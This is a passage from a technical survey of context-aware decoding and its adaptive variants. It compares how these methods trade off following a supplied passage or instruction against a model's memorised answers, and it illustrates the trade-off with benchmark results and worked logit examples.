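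Jiang and colleagues report the least favourable evidence for CAD. They identified facts that each of four models had wrong, then supplied a passage with the right answer, which is the situation CAD is meant for. With α = 1, CAD lowered exact-match accuracy in all four models, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.5% to 25.75%. Regular decoding with the passage already got most of these questions right, so CAD had few errors to correct and could turn many right answers into wrong ones.

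### The cost on unaltered questions

Shi and colleagues' table contains a hint of this problem. On unaltered Natural Questions, where the passage gives the true answer, six of the eight models improved, but FLAN-T5 11B fell from 85.5% to 82.5% and FLAN-T5 3B from 81.8% to 80.3%. They attribute the drops to FLAN-T5's instruction training, which had included Natural Questions.

Instruction training does not seem to be the whole reason, because CAD also hurt models without it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with the correct passage in the prompt, CAD lowered FLAN-T5 11B's score from 57.84% to 47.56%. It lowered the scores of four models without instruction training (Falcon 40B, OPT 66B, Llama 65B and Llama-2 70B) by 3 to 9 points. Two of these come from families that had gained from CAD in 2023. FLAN-T5's drop was the largest of the five, so its training may have contributed. These results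 call for some caution because Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of CAD, as the original code was not yet available.

Jiang and colleagues found much larger losses with α = 1. On the unaltered questions, Llama3-8B fell from 31.61% to 14.76% and Qwen2.5-7B from 60.35% to 21.85%. A high starting score doesn't explain the losses either, since Llama3-8B started with almost the same score as GPT-Neo 3B had in 2023, which gained 8 points.

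Much of the damage comes from answers that are too long or too short. A model stops by producing an end token, which has a logit like any other token, and CAD exaggerates even a small effect of the context on that logit. When Jiang and colleagues asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B with α = 1 did not stop at "Sudan" but went on copying the sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon, and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of web pages, because when a token is very unlikely without the context, a small rise in its probability can produce a huge ratio between its probabilities with and without the context.

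*DeCoRe* uses a scoring method that penalizes answers for stopping early but not for running on. Under this scoring, CAD barely changed the two Llama-3 models' scores on unaltered questions (from 69.68% to 69.83% for the smaller one). This is consistent with long answers accounting for much of the loss elsewhere, although the models and prompts also differed.

CAD can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) gave a model a passage naming Michael Gambon and asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered correctly both with and without the passage, but with CAD it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

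Some invented probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose that without the passage, "Gambon" has a probability of 0.98 and "Harris" 0.001. The passage mentions Harris, the first actor, which raises "Harris" to 0.04 and lowers "Gambon" to 0.95. With α = 1, CAD squares each new probability and divides the result by the old one. "Harris" then scores 1.6 and "Gambon" 0.92, so CAD ranks "Harris" higher despite its 4% probability. CAD can favor a rival that rises fortyfold from near zero over an answer to which the model already gave a high probability, because that answer has almost no room to rise.

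Developers can limit this by lowering α, and several later methods adjust α for each token according to how much the two runs' predictions differ. Other forms of contrastive decoding keep the whole prompt and compare the model's predictions with those of a weaker model or an earlier layer.

### Two runs, open scores and a prompt in two parts

CAD runs the model twice for every token. The extra run has a shorter prompt, and a developer can do both runs at once on suitable hardware, but the total computation for the answer roughly doubles. Zhao and colleagues report that their method, which compares three sets of scores, takes about three times as long as regular decoding.

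The method also needs the model's scores, or logits, for its whole vocabulary. Tao and Agrawal could not run CAD or its relatives on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface does not expose these scores. People who run an open model themselves can use CAD, as can the companies that own closed models, but people who use a commercial assistant through a website or an ordinary programming interface cannot.

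Context-aware decoding also requires a prompt that is split into context and query. The code in *Unofficial re-implementation of Trusting Your Evidence* takes these as separate inputs, and its example puts the instruction in one and "Better late than" in the other. A system that looks up documents and adds them to a question already has this split, but when a user types everything as one message, the developer has to work out where to divide it.

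Researchers don't agree on which standard tests CAD applies to. Shi and colleagues treated memo-trap's instruction as the context. Gema and colleagues considered CAD applicable only to tasks with additional context, such as a document, and left its memo-trap score blank. With the instruction removed, a base model that receives "Better late than" will probably continue the proverb, but an assistant trained for conversation might ask what the user wants. In that case, the run without the context doesn't measure the habit that CAD is supposed to subtract.

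A chain of thought may also weaken the effect of CAD, because both runs share the text that the model has written so far. If the model starts by writing that the quote has to end in "early", the run without the instruction now has that information in its input too. The two sets of scores should then move closer together, which leaves CAD a smaller difference to amplify when the model gives its answer.

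### Why an altered puzzle has no clean cut

In an altered puzzle, the text that determines the correct answer is mixed with text that triggers the model's habitual answer. For example, on the ants puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL*, models answered three quarters when the correct answer was zero.

CAD can strengthen the wrong answer if the puzzle is split in the obvious way, with the description of the ants as the context and the final question, about the probability of a collision, as the query. The model recalls that answer, "three quarters", because of the triangle and the ants, which the bare question leaves out. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the full puzzle gives "three quarters" a logit of 4.0 and "zero" 3.0, while the bare question gives them 0.0 and 1.0. With α = 1, CAD scores "three quarters" at 8.0 and "zero" at 5.0. The wrong answer's lead grows from 1 to 3 because the context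 had raised its logit more than the right answer's.

There is evidence that language models can recall the rest of a familiar text when given part of it. *The Riddle Riddle* describes a test in which nine models had to continue well-known riddles from the first 40% of the words. All nine completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", although no model could complete some of the others. An altered puzzle usually keeps far more than 40% of the original wording. Any of that wording left in the query or included in the context may lead the model to give the old answer.

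A developer could remove only the changed words, but would first have to know which words those are, and it would then be easier to tell the model what changed. Some alterations, such as those in the chameleon and locker puzzles, can't be undone by removing words, so the developer would have to put the original puzzle's wording back.

One could also add an instruction to take the puzzle literally and treat that instruction as the context. Both runs then include the whole puzzle, and CAD amplifies whatever the instruction changes. But the guarantee of correctness that Yan and colleagues added to their problems recovered little of the lost accuracy, so there may be little to amplify. A stronger contrast could also further lower accuracy on the original problems, which the guarantee already reduced.

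A model usually reaches the answer to a puzzle after several steps. If it recites a step from the original puzzle's solution, that step becomes part of the text in both runs, with and without the context. The subtraction then does not remove it, even if the context was separated well from the rest of the prompt. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models gave the original solution to about a fifth of their altered puzzles.

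There appears to be no published test of CAD on altered puzzles. The case against it here rests on how the rule works, so an experiment could still show that some cut does better than expected. Unpuzzles would suit such an experiment because it pairs each altered puzzle with its original, which could serve as the prompt to subtract.

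## Other contrasts: smaller models, earlier layers and negative prompts

Where CAD uses a run without the context, other forms of contrastive decoding use a smaller model, a shortened prompt, an earlier layer of the network or a different prompt. Researchers designed most of them for other problems, such as repetitive text and false statements, so they may not help when a model completes a proverb in its usual form even though the prompt asks for something else.

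A short calculation gives a test for all of them. Let L be the habitual word's lead over the requested word in the normal run, measured in logits, and S its lead in the run that the rule subtracts. With contrast strength α, the lead becomes:

L + α(L − S)

The lead shrinks only if S is greater than L, meaning the subtracted run must favour the habit more strongly than the normal run does. CAD usually meets this condition on memo-trap, because the model prefers "never" even more without the request for "early".

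### A smaller model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to stop large models from writing repetitive text. Small models repeat themselves even more, so their rule rewards tokens that a large "expert" finds more likely than a small "amateur" does:

score(i) = log p_expert(i) − log p_amateur(i)

The amateur was the smallest model in the expert's family, such as the 125-million-parameter OPT for the 13-billion one. The rule considers only tokens that the expert gives at least a tenth of the probability of its top token. Without this cutoff, the nonsense token "NetMessage" would have won in one example, because the expert gave it a probability of about 3 in a billion and the amateur gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower.

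The cutoff would have prevented the invented error in which CAD chose "Harris" at 4% over "Gambon" at 95%. But it also prevents any correction when the habitual word is more than ten times as likely as the requested one, which is when correction is most needed.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the rule in the same form as CAD:

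score(i) = (1 + α) z_expert(i) − α z_amateur(i)

With α = 0.5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, LLaMA-65B's score on school mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 56.8%. Its score on a trivia test fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. O'Brien and Lewis describe the rule as accentuating what the expert has learned and the amateur has not.

That could be a drawback on memo-trap, where a larger model may have learned the proverb better. In an invented example, after the request for "early", the large model gives "never" a lead of 2 and the small model gives it a lead of 1. With α = 0.5, the lead grows to 2.5, and the odds for "never" rise from about 7 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The small model's lead would have to be more than three times the large model's to reverse the choice at this α.

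Whether the subtraction helps therefore depends on which two models a developer picks. On memo-trap, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did worse than both the smallest and the largest versions. Subtracting the smallest version from the 62-billion one should make the usual endings more likely, while subtracting the 62-billion one from the largest should make them less likely. These predictions are rough, because accuracy shows which word is more likely but not by how much.

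Gema and colleagues came close to testing this when they subtracted the predictions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from those of the 70-billion-parameter version. Memo-trap accuracy rose from 66.52% to 67.55%, which cut errors by about 3%. The result doesn't settle the worry either way, because the smaller model scored 64.40% on its own and the two models probably had similar tendencies.

The same subtraction lowered accuracy on NQ-Swap from 76.11% to 68.37%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions with a passage, from 71.07% to 65.80%, so the harm was not specific to conflicts. A likely cause is that the rule penalizes whatever the small model assigns high probability, and the small model can often copy the right answer from the passage too. O'Brien and Lewis found that contrastive decoding made their models copy less from the prompt. That may help in mathematics, but NQ-Swap requires copying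 a name from the passage.

Gema and colleagues' own method, DeCoRe, uses an amateur that is bad at copying. They switch off the model's "retrieval heads", the attention heads most responsible for copying information from a long text, and subtract the damaged model's scores from the intact model's, more strongly when the intact model is less certain. A model that can't retrieve the instruction should fall back on its prior, as the test above requires. DeCoRe raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 64.40% to 74.87% on memo-trap (29% recovery) and from 60.62% to 66.08% on NQ-Swap (14%), with no loss on unaltered questions.

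They also used the 8-billion-parameter model with its retrieval heads switched off as the amateur for the 70-billion one. NQ-Swap accuracy was almost unchanged at 75.90%, compared with 68.37% with the intact amateur. This supports the copying explanation, although the two rules also set the contrast strength differently. With the damaged amateur, however, the large model's score on a test of following instructions such as minimum word counts fell from 77.45% to 61.37%.

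### A shortened prompt

Before either of these methods, Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, compared a model's prediction from the full prompt with its prediction from only the end of it:

p(i) ∝ p_full(i)^(1 + α) × p_short(i)^(−α)

In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and is later asked her name again. After "My name is", the model assigns a probability of 1.9% to "Alex" and 1.7% to "Natasha". Without the earlier lines, the probability of "Natasha" drops to 0.0042%. With α = 0.5, the combined rule gives "Natasha" 20.5% and "Alex" 2.2%.

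Whitammer and colleagues tested the rule on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage and usually needs the earlier sentences to get it right. With boosting, the smallest GPT-2 beat an unboosted GPT-3 model about twenty times its size. Larger models needed less correction. The best setting, converted to α in the formula above, fell from 1.5 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.25 for the largest GPT-3.

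Whether this helps with a habit depends on where the decisive words are in the prompt. If the request for "early" comes first and "Better late than" comes last, the shortened prompt keeps the proverb and drops the request, so the rule works like CAD. If the order is reversed, the shortened prompt drops the proverb instead, and the rule amplifies the proverb's influence. In a puzzle, the altered word can be anywhere. Once the model has written a few lines of working, the shortened prompt may contain only that working.

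### An earlier layer

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, needs neither a second model nor a second prompt. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the network's final step, which turns a vector into logits, to the vector from an earlier layer as well. This gives a second prediction to subtract:

score(i) = log p_final(i) − log p_early(i)

For each new token, DoLa searches a preselected group of layers for the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It then applies the same cutoff that Li, Holtzman and colleagues used.

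The aim is to bring out facts the model has stored. When a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" may be fairly probable at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes likely only in the later ones. Subtracting an early layer's scores from the final layer's therefore favours "Olympia".

This method is poorly suited to a habit problem, because the model has also stored the usual ending of a proverb. In Rana's measurements, the last six layers pushed harder toward the forbidden word when the model broke the rule, and subtracting an earlier layer could exaggerate that push. Chuang and colleagues found that when LLaMA-7B copied words from the question, its predictions had mostly settled by the middle layers. A requested word copied from the prompt would then gain little from the contrast.

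DoLa has hardly any effect on these tests. Gema and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's memo-trap accuracy by about one point and raised its NQ-Swap accuracy by less than half a point. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it on four models in *FastMem*, and no score on either test changed by more than 1.4 points. The cutoff may be part of the reason, since it rules out every alternative when one word is far more probable than the rest.

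### A missing or negative prompt

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation, where it makes pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. With c as the user's prompt and n as the prompt to move away from, the score is:

log p(i | n) + γ [log p(i | c) − log p(i | n)]

Setting γ to 1 gives regular decoding, and setting it to 1 + α gives the CAD formula. The methods differ in what n contains. In the basic version, n is empty or nearly empty. On the standard benchmarks, Sanchez and colleagues kept only the last token of the prompt. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on trivia questions.

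An empty negative prompt n does not isolate the habit. "Never" becomes likely only after "Better late than", so a run without those words should give it little lead over "early". The rule amplifies the effect of the whole prompt, including the words that trigger the habit. If S is zero and L and α are both 1, the lead of "never" doubles.

A negative prompt is more promising because the developer can choose text that produces the unwanted answer. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) combines a negative prompt with a plausibility cutoff, which prevents the subtraction from promoting tokens that are very unlikely under the real prompt.

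### Subtracting the original puzzle

For an altered puzzle, the obvious negative prompt is the original. The rule would then be:

score(i) = (1 + α) z_altered(i) − α z_original(i)

Suppose again that the altered ant puzzle, in which all the ants walk clockwise, gives "three quarters" a logit of 4.0 and "zero" 3.0, and that the original puzzle gives them 6.0 and 0.0. With α = 1, "three quarters" scores 2.0 and "zero" 6.0, so the correct answer wins. When CAD subtracted the bare question, the wrong answer's lead grew. The new rule would still fail if the model ignored the word "clockwise" altogether, because the two sets of scores would be almost the same.

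It would also be harmless on a famous puzzle in its usual wording, because the two prompts would be identical and the subtraction would have no effect.

The main difficulty is finding the original puzzle. A developer would need a collection of well-known puzzles and a reliable way to match them to questions, or would have to ask the model to recall the familiar version. A bad match could push the model away from a correct answer to an ordinary question. An alteration that leaves the answer unchanged could have the same effect, unless the model was confident enough in the answer for the cutoff to protect it. Like CAD, the rule would need the logits and would have trouble with recited steps. A developer who has found the original could instead show it to the model and point out the difference, so the subtraction would be worthwhile only if it worked better than that.

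It is unclear whether anyone has contrasted two complete prompts to make a model answer the question as stated, but the method has worked for other purposes. In Sanchez and colleagues' evaluation, human raters preferred the assistant GPT4All 75% of the time when it used classifier-free guidance with negative prompts. *SH2* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) appends a list of the prompt's least predictable words to the prompt and subtracts the scores for the plain prompt. This raised LLaMA-7B from 41.21% to 55.63% on one measure of truthfulness.

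SH2's way of choosing words might suit altered puzzles. A changed word is often hard to predict from the familiar text around it, so SH2 could find the change without access to the original puzzle. It would miss changes made by deleting words, as in the locker puzzle. Kai and colleagues tested SH2 only on factual accuracy and false statements.

### How decoding compares with changes inside the network

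Some researchers have compared decoding rules with methods that alter the network itself. Methods that alter the network need more access to the model than CAD does, but they show how well a model could do on the same questions.

IRCAN, from Shi, Jin and colleagues, looks for neurons that help the model use the context. It scores each neuron by how much the probability of the correct answer changes as the neuron's activity moves from its level without the context to its level with it, then multiplies the weights of the neurons that score highly across many examples. JuICE, the attention-head method from Li, Chen and Tong, runs the model once to record the output of a few selected heads, then adds a scaled copy of that output in a second run. FastMem briefly trains the last feed-forward block to reproduce the prompt, or part of it, before the model answers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 2,500-token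 input, this training took under two seconds on a server with eight A800 processors.

The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, recovery measured against a ceiling of 100. The JuICE rows for memo-trap cover only the proverb endings.

| Test | Model | Untreated | CAD | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo-trap | LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 | 44.6 (27%) | IRCAN: 56.1 (42%) |
| Memo-trap | Llama-3-8B | 20.3 | 39.7 (24%) | IRCAN: 47.8 (34%) |
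| Memo-trap | LLaMA-2-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 (3%) | JuICE: 77.1 (69%) |
| Memo-trap | Llama-3-8B | 24.5 | 33.1 (11%) | JuICE: 75.4 (67%) |
| Memo-trap | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 92.4 (66%) | FastMem: 86.1 (37%) |
| NQ-Swap | LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 | 29.8 (7%) | JuICE: 49.5 (33%) |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-3-8B | 18.5 | 34.7 (20%) | JuICE: 35.3 (21%) |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 63.0 | 72.2 (25%) | FastMem: 74.6 (31%) |

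On memo-trap, the base models with CAD score well below what they can achieve. The gap is clearest for Gemma-2B, which gained about as little from IRCAN as from CAD but scored far higher with JuICE. The comparison somewhat favours the internal methods, because IRCAN and JuICE both use questions with known answers to choose what to change.

CAD and IRCAN also seem to fix partly different errors. Together they brought LLaMA-2-7B to 61.83% on memo-trap, more than either achieved alone.

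CAD beat FastMem on memo-trap in all four models that Zhu and colleagues tested. (FastMem's headline score of 97.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was achieved with two worked examples in the prompt, and the model scored 96.8% with those examples alone.) But CAD lowered accuracy more on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several passages, CAD lowered Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's score from 60.2% to 42.9%, while FastMem lowered it to 59.4%.

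## Adjusting the contrast when text and memory agree or the text is wrong

CAD uses one value of α for a whole set of questions, even though some passages in the set correct the model's memory, some repeat it, and some are false. A fixed contrast can do harm in the last two cases. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several rules that adjust the contrast for each question or each token. These rules usually do less damage than CAD with α = 1, but some can never correct an altered proverb.

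### What a fixed contrast costs

Jiang and colleagues built a test called TriState-Bench that separates the three situations. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and asked each model three versions of a question about each fact without any passage. A fact counted as known if the model got all three right and as unknown if it got all three wrong. They then made three sets of 400 questions for each model:

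- Correction pairs an unknown fact with a true passage.
- Agreement pairs a known fact with a true passage.
- Resistance pairs a known fact with a false passage.

CAD lowered all four models' scores on the correction set. The table gives exact-match scores for the other two sets, with α = 1 for CAD.

| Model | Agreement, regular decoding | Agreement, CAD | Resistance, no passage | Resistance, regular decoding | Resistance, CAD |
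|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 64.75 | 21.25 | 91.50 | 4.50 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.75 | 25.00 | 71.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.00 | 36.25 | 74.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 93.75 | 72.50 | 94.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |

When passage and memory agreed, CAD lost between 21 and 58 points. Even a passage with no new information shifts many probabilities a little, and CAD amplifies these shifts. *AdaCAD* measured how much CAD reorders the 20 most probable tokens, using a rank correlation in which 1 means no reordering. The correlation was 0.56 on swapped facts and 0.57 on passages that agreed with the model, so CAD disturbed the ranking about as much when passage and memory agreed as when they conflicted.

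When the passage was false, the passage itself caused most of the errors. Without a passage, all four models gave Paris as the capital of France. With a passage that named Lyon, they answered Lyon even under regular decoding. CAD removed most of the few remaining right answers, and it makes the wrong answer more certain. If "Paris" leads by 5 logits without the passage and "Lyon" leads by 2 with it, CAD with α = 1 raises the lead of "Lyon" to 9. However, the prompt limited the models to the references supplied, so "Lyon" follows the instruction even though it is false.

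Search systems also return pages that are merely unhelpful. In *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave models the top search result for each question, whatever its quality. On trivia questions where that result didn't help, Llama2-7B scored 33.50% with regular decoding and 24.75% with CAD. Even where the result was helpful, CAD lowered the score from 87.40% to 73.69%.

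### Setting the contrast by how far the two predictions differ

The simplest remedy is to make α large when the model's predictions with and without the passage differ, and small when they are alike. AdaCAD does this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For distributions P and Q with average M, the divergence is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i) / M(i)]

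It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. AdaCAD recomputes it for every token and uses it as α in CAD's formula.

In a small example, the question is who wrote *Dracula* and only two names are possible. From memory, the model gives "Stoker" 90% and "Curie" 10%. A swapped passage reverses the two figures. The two predictions average to 50% for each name, and their divergence is 0.53, so AdaCAD applies a contrast about half as strong as CAD's usual setting. If an unaltered passage instead raises "Stoker" from 90% to 95%, the divergence is below 0.01, and AdaCAD leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

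*AdaCAD* introduced NQ-Synth to test the method when text and memory agree. Llama-3-70B answered 500 of the Natural Questions from memory, and software replaced the correct answers in the passages with the model's own, whether or not they were true. The model then scored 88.2% with regular decoding, 86.4% with AdaCAD and 64.0% with CAD. The highest α that AdaCAD used in an answer averaged 0.28 on NQ-Synth and 0.45 on NQ-Swap, so the measure responded to conflict.

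This protection made AdaCAD less effective than CAD on swapped facts. AdaCAD raised the NQ-Swap score from 51.6% to 62.8%, recovering 23% of the gap to 100%, while CAD raised it to 79.6%, recovering 58%.

A developer could also use a lower fixed α. On five ordinary question sets, Llama3-8B averaged 43.3% under CAD with α = 1, and 59.2% with the best α for each set (0.25 or 0.5). AdaCAD averaged 62.6% without tuning. Regular decoding averaged 62.9%, so on these questions AdaCAD avoided nearly all of CAD's losses but did not improve on regular decoding.

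### Other signals of conflict

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, proposed COIECD, which checks for conflict token by token. The method assumes that natural text is neither too surprising nor too predictable. For each candidate token, it computes the information content (the negative logarithm of the token's probability with the passage) and subtracts the entropy (the average information content) of the prediction without the passage. If the result falls outside a certain range, COIECD treats the token as conflicting and applies CAD's formula to it. At the setting Yuan and colleagues used, other tokens keep their regular scores.

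The published formula works more simply than this description suggests, because the entropy is the same for every candidate token and cancels when softmax turns the differences into probabilities. The test then depends only on the prediction with the passage. Leaving aside extremely unlikely tokens, COIECD treats a token as conflicting if it has more than a quarter of the top token's probability, provided that at least one token besides the top one does. In effect, it applies CAD when the model is undecided between two or more tokens.

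COIECD protected ordinary answers. Yuan and colleagues sorted Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with LLaMA2-13B's memory. Without conflict, regular decoding scored 73.05%, CAD 67.50% and COIECD 72.37%. With conflict, both methods improved slightly on regular decoding's 38.45%, with CAD scoring 40.53% and COIECD 39.88%. COIECD was less protective on yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, where it lowered the no-conflict score from 96.54% to 90.80% but raised the conflict score from 57.36% to 80.29%.

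*CoCoA* combines three signals. The first is a divergence that is more sensitive than AdaCAD's to changes among unlikely tokens. The second is how much the passage reduces the entropy of the prediction, and the third is the gap between the two most probable tokens once the model has the passage. Together they set a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the final prediction is a weighted mix:

q(i) ∝ p_context(i)^λ × p_prior(i)^(1 − λ)

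The reported scores are the best of any rule here, with 80.8% on NQ-Swap and 86.6% on NQ-Synth for Llama3-70B. Removing the third signal lowered Llama3-8B's score on NQ-Swap from 79.15% to 65.20%.

It is unclear which rule produced these results. According to the paper's text, a stronger conflict should increase the weight on the passage, but in the published formula a higher conflict score lowers it. Jiang and colleagues also found that the public code adds a further contrast and fixes λ at 0.5 by default, which makes it the same as CAD with α = 0.5. In their own tests, CoCoA and CAD with α = 0.5 had identical scores for Llama2-13B on all three sets of TriState-Bench, but CoCoA's scores for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were mostly much lower than CAD's. CoCoA also lowered Llama3-8B's score on unaltered Natural Questions from 31.61% to 22.23%, whereas *CoCoA* reports a rise from 44.63% to 49.30%.

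The newest of these methods is DCRD, introduced in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). For every attention head, it computes how attention is divided between the passage and the text the model has written so far. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses these figures to predict whether passage and memory conflict. If it predicts no conflict, the model answers with regular decoding. Otherwise, DCRD applies CAD's formula and uses the same figures to adjust α between 0.5 and 1.

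Zhou and colleagues also wrote a 4,466-item test, ConflictKG. They changed facts from the Wikidata database and had a language model write a fluent passage around each one, which avoids the leftover clues in NQ-Swap. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama3-70B on the first two tests and for Llama3-8B on ConflictKG.

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) | ConflictKG, conflict | ConflictKG, no conflict |
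|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 | 58.3 | 77.5 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 66.2 | 74.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 | – | – |
| DCRD | – | – | 73.8 | 85.0 |

On no-conflict questions, DCRD scores 7.5 points higher than regular decoding's 77.5%, which is puzzling because a perfect classifier would send all of these questions to regular decoding. Unless something else differed between the runs, the gain must come from questions that the classifier mistakenly sent to contrastive decoding. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to routing questions to regular decoding, but that alone cannot raise the score above regular decoding's.

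In an experiment with Llama2-7B on ConflictKG, CAD scored 77.5% overall. DCRD scored 78.6% when it applied its contrast to every question. Adding the classifier, which was right 84.7% of the time, raised the score to 81.1%. With a classifier trained on NQ-Swap instead of ConflictKG, DCRD scored 76.9%, slightly below CAD, so a developer would probably need labelled examples that resemble the questions the model will answer.

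### One formula for all these rules

Jiang and colleagues showed that CAD and its adaptive relatives belong to one family. Each multiplies powers of the same two predictions:

q(i) ∝ p_prior(i)^(1 − τ) × p_context(i)^τ

With τ = 0, the model ignores the passage, and with τ = 1, it decodes as usual. Values between 0 and 1 mix the predictions made with and without the passage, which Jiang and colleagues call interpolation. Values above 1 push the prediction away from the prior, which they call extrapolation. CAD uses τ = 1 + α. AdaCAD's τ is also always at least 1, and COIECD applies different values of τ to different tokens at the same step.

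The formula shows exactly when a rule will change its choice between two tokens. Let a be the right token and b its rival. Write ℓ_prior for a's lead over b in logits without the passage and ℓ_context for its lead with the passage. A negative lead means that b is ahead. The lead under the rule is a weighted sum:

ℓ(τ) = (1 − τ) ℓ_prior + τ ℓ_context

It reaches zero at the reversal threshold:

τ* = −ℓ_prior / (ℓ_context − ℓ_prior)

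Jiang and colleagues define the correction case mathematically as one where the model ranks the wrong token higher from memory and the right token higher with the passage. The threshold then lies between 0 and 1, so regular decoding is already past it. In the resistance case, the rankings are reversed. The threshold again lies between 0 and 1, but the answer is right only below it. A fixed τ suits both cases only if it is above the correction threshold and below the resistance threshold.

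As τ increased from 0 to 0.75, Llama3-8B's score on the correction set rose from 2% to about 71%, while its resistance score fell from about 92% to 18%. At τ = 0.5, the two scores were about 41% and 43%.

Jiang and colleagues therefore designed a rule, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), that can move τ in either direction. For each token, ARR compares the model's highest token probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, ARR sets τ to 1 plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Otherwise, it sets τ to 1 minus the divergence, which moves the prediction back toward the prior.

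On the resistance set, the four models' scores rose from 1.00–5.25 under regular decoding to 15.75–33.25, a recovery of 16% to 33% relative to their scores without the false passage. Llama3-8B's correction score also rose, from 59.50 to 75.00, but the other three models' correction scores fell by 2 to 4 points. Results varied more on unaltered Natural Questions, where Llama3-8B gained about 5 points but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.35 to 48.38.

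ARR did more harm in the instruction-tuned versions of these models. For Llama2-13B, the resistance score rose from 0.50 to 11.00, but the correction score fell from 77.00 to 59.20. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the models being better at reading passages than at recalling facts, so relying more on memory hurts more than it helps.

### Where the proverbs fall on this scale

The mathematical definition of correction does not cover a failed altered proverb, because it assumes that the model ranks the right word above the wrong one once it has the context. When a model writes "never" after a request for "early", the right word's lead is negative both with and without the instruction. If the instruction has at least weakened the habit, the threshold τ* is above 1. In the worked proverb, "never" led by 6 without the instruction and by 1 with it, so τ* is 1.2.

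Jiang and colleagues write that correction requires extrapolation, but by their own formula it doesn't, since regular decoding already picks the right token. Extrapolation can correct the answer only when context has moved the model toward the right token, but not far enough. Their correction set must include some such items, because they chose items by what the model knew and not by the two leads. But the standard example of a case that needs extrapolation is a memo-trap failure.

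A rule that keeps τ at or below 1 cannot repair such a failure, because if "never" is the top word in both predictions, it is also the top word in any weighted mix of them. CoCoA's published formula has this limitation. So does the method that Kim and colleagues designed for unhelpful search results, which sets τ to the entropy of the prediction without the passage divided by the sum of the two entropies. This gives little weight to a passage that leaves the model less certain. With irrelevant pages, the method raised Llama2-7B's score on trivia questions from 33.50% to 42.06%, but on NQ-Swap it did only about as well as regular decoding.

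The table applies each rule to the worked proverb. It counts only the two words, and a negative lead means that "early" is ahead.

| Rule | τ | Lead of "never" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular decoding | 1 | 1.0 | never |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | −4.0 | early |
| COIECD | 2 | −4.0 | early |
| CoCoA, default public code | 1.5 | −1.5 | early |
| AdaCAD | 1.14 | 0.3 | never |
| ARR | 0.86 | 1.7 | never |
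| Kim and colleagues | 0.03 | 5.9 | never |
| CoCoA, published formula | 0.03 | 5.9 | never |

The last two rules almost cancel the instruction's effect. The model is nearly certain of "never" without the instruction but uncertain between two words with it, and both rules treat that uncertainty as a sign that the added text is unhelpful. ARR has a milder form of this problem. Whenever an instruction makes a habitual word less likely but leaves it in first place, the highest probability falls, and ARR shifts the output back toward that word.

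AdaCAD corrects in the right direction but by too little. The divergence is large when the context has already changed the answer, as in the *Dracula* example, and smaller when the model still gives its habitual answer. With only two possible words, AdaCAD's α cannot exceed 0.31 as long as "never" leads in both runs. It can still reverse the choice when the remaining lead is small. If the instruction had cut the lead of "never" to 0.5, α would be 0.21, more than the 0.09 needed.

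COIECD succeeds here because "early" is more than a quarter as likely as "never". If "never" were five times as likely as "early", COIECD would not adjust either word. DCRD would choose "early" if its classifier detected a conflict, because α would then be at least 0.5. But Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on questions with passages, so it might not detect a conflict between a proverb and an instruction.

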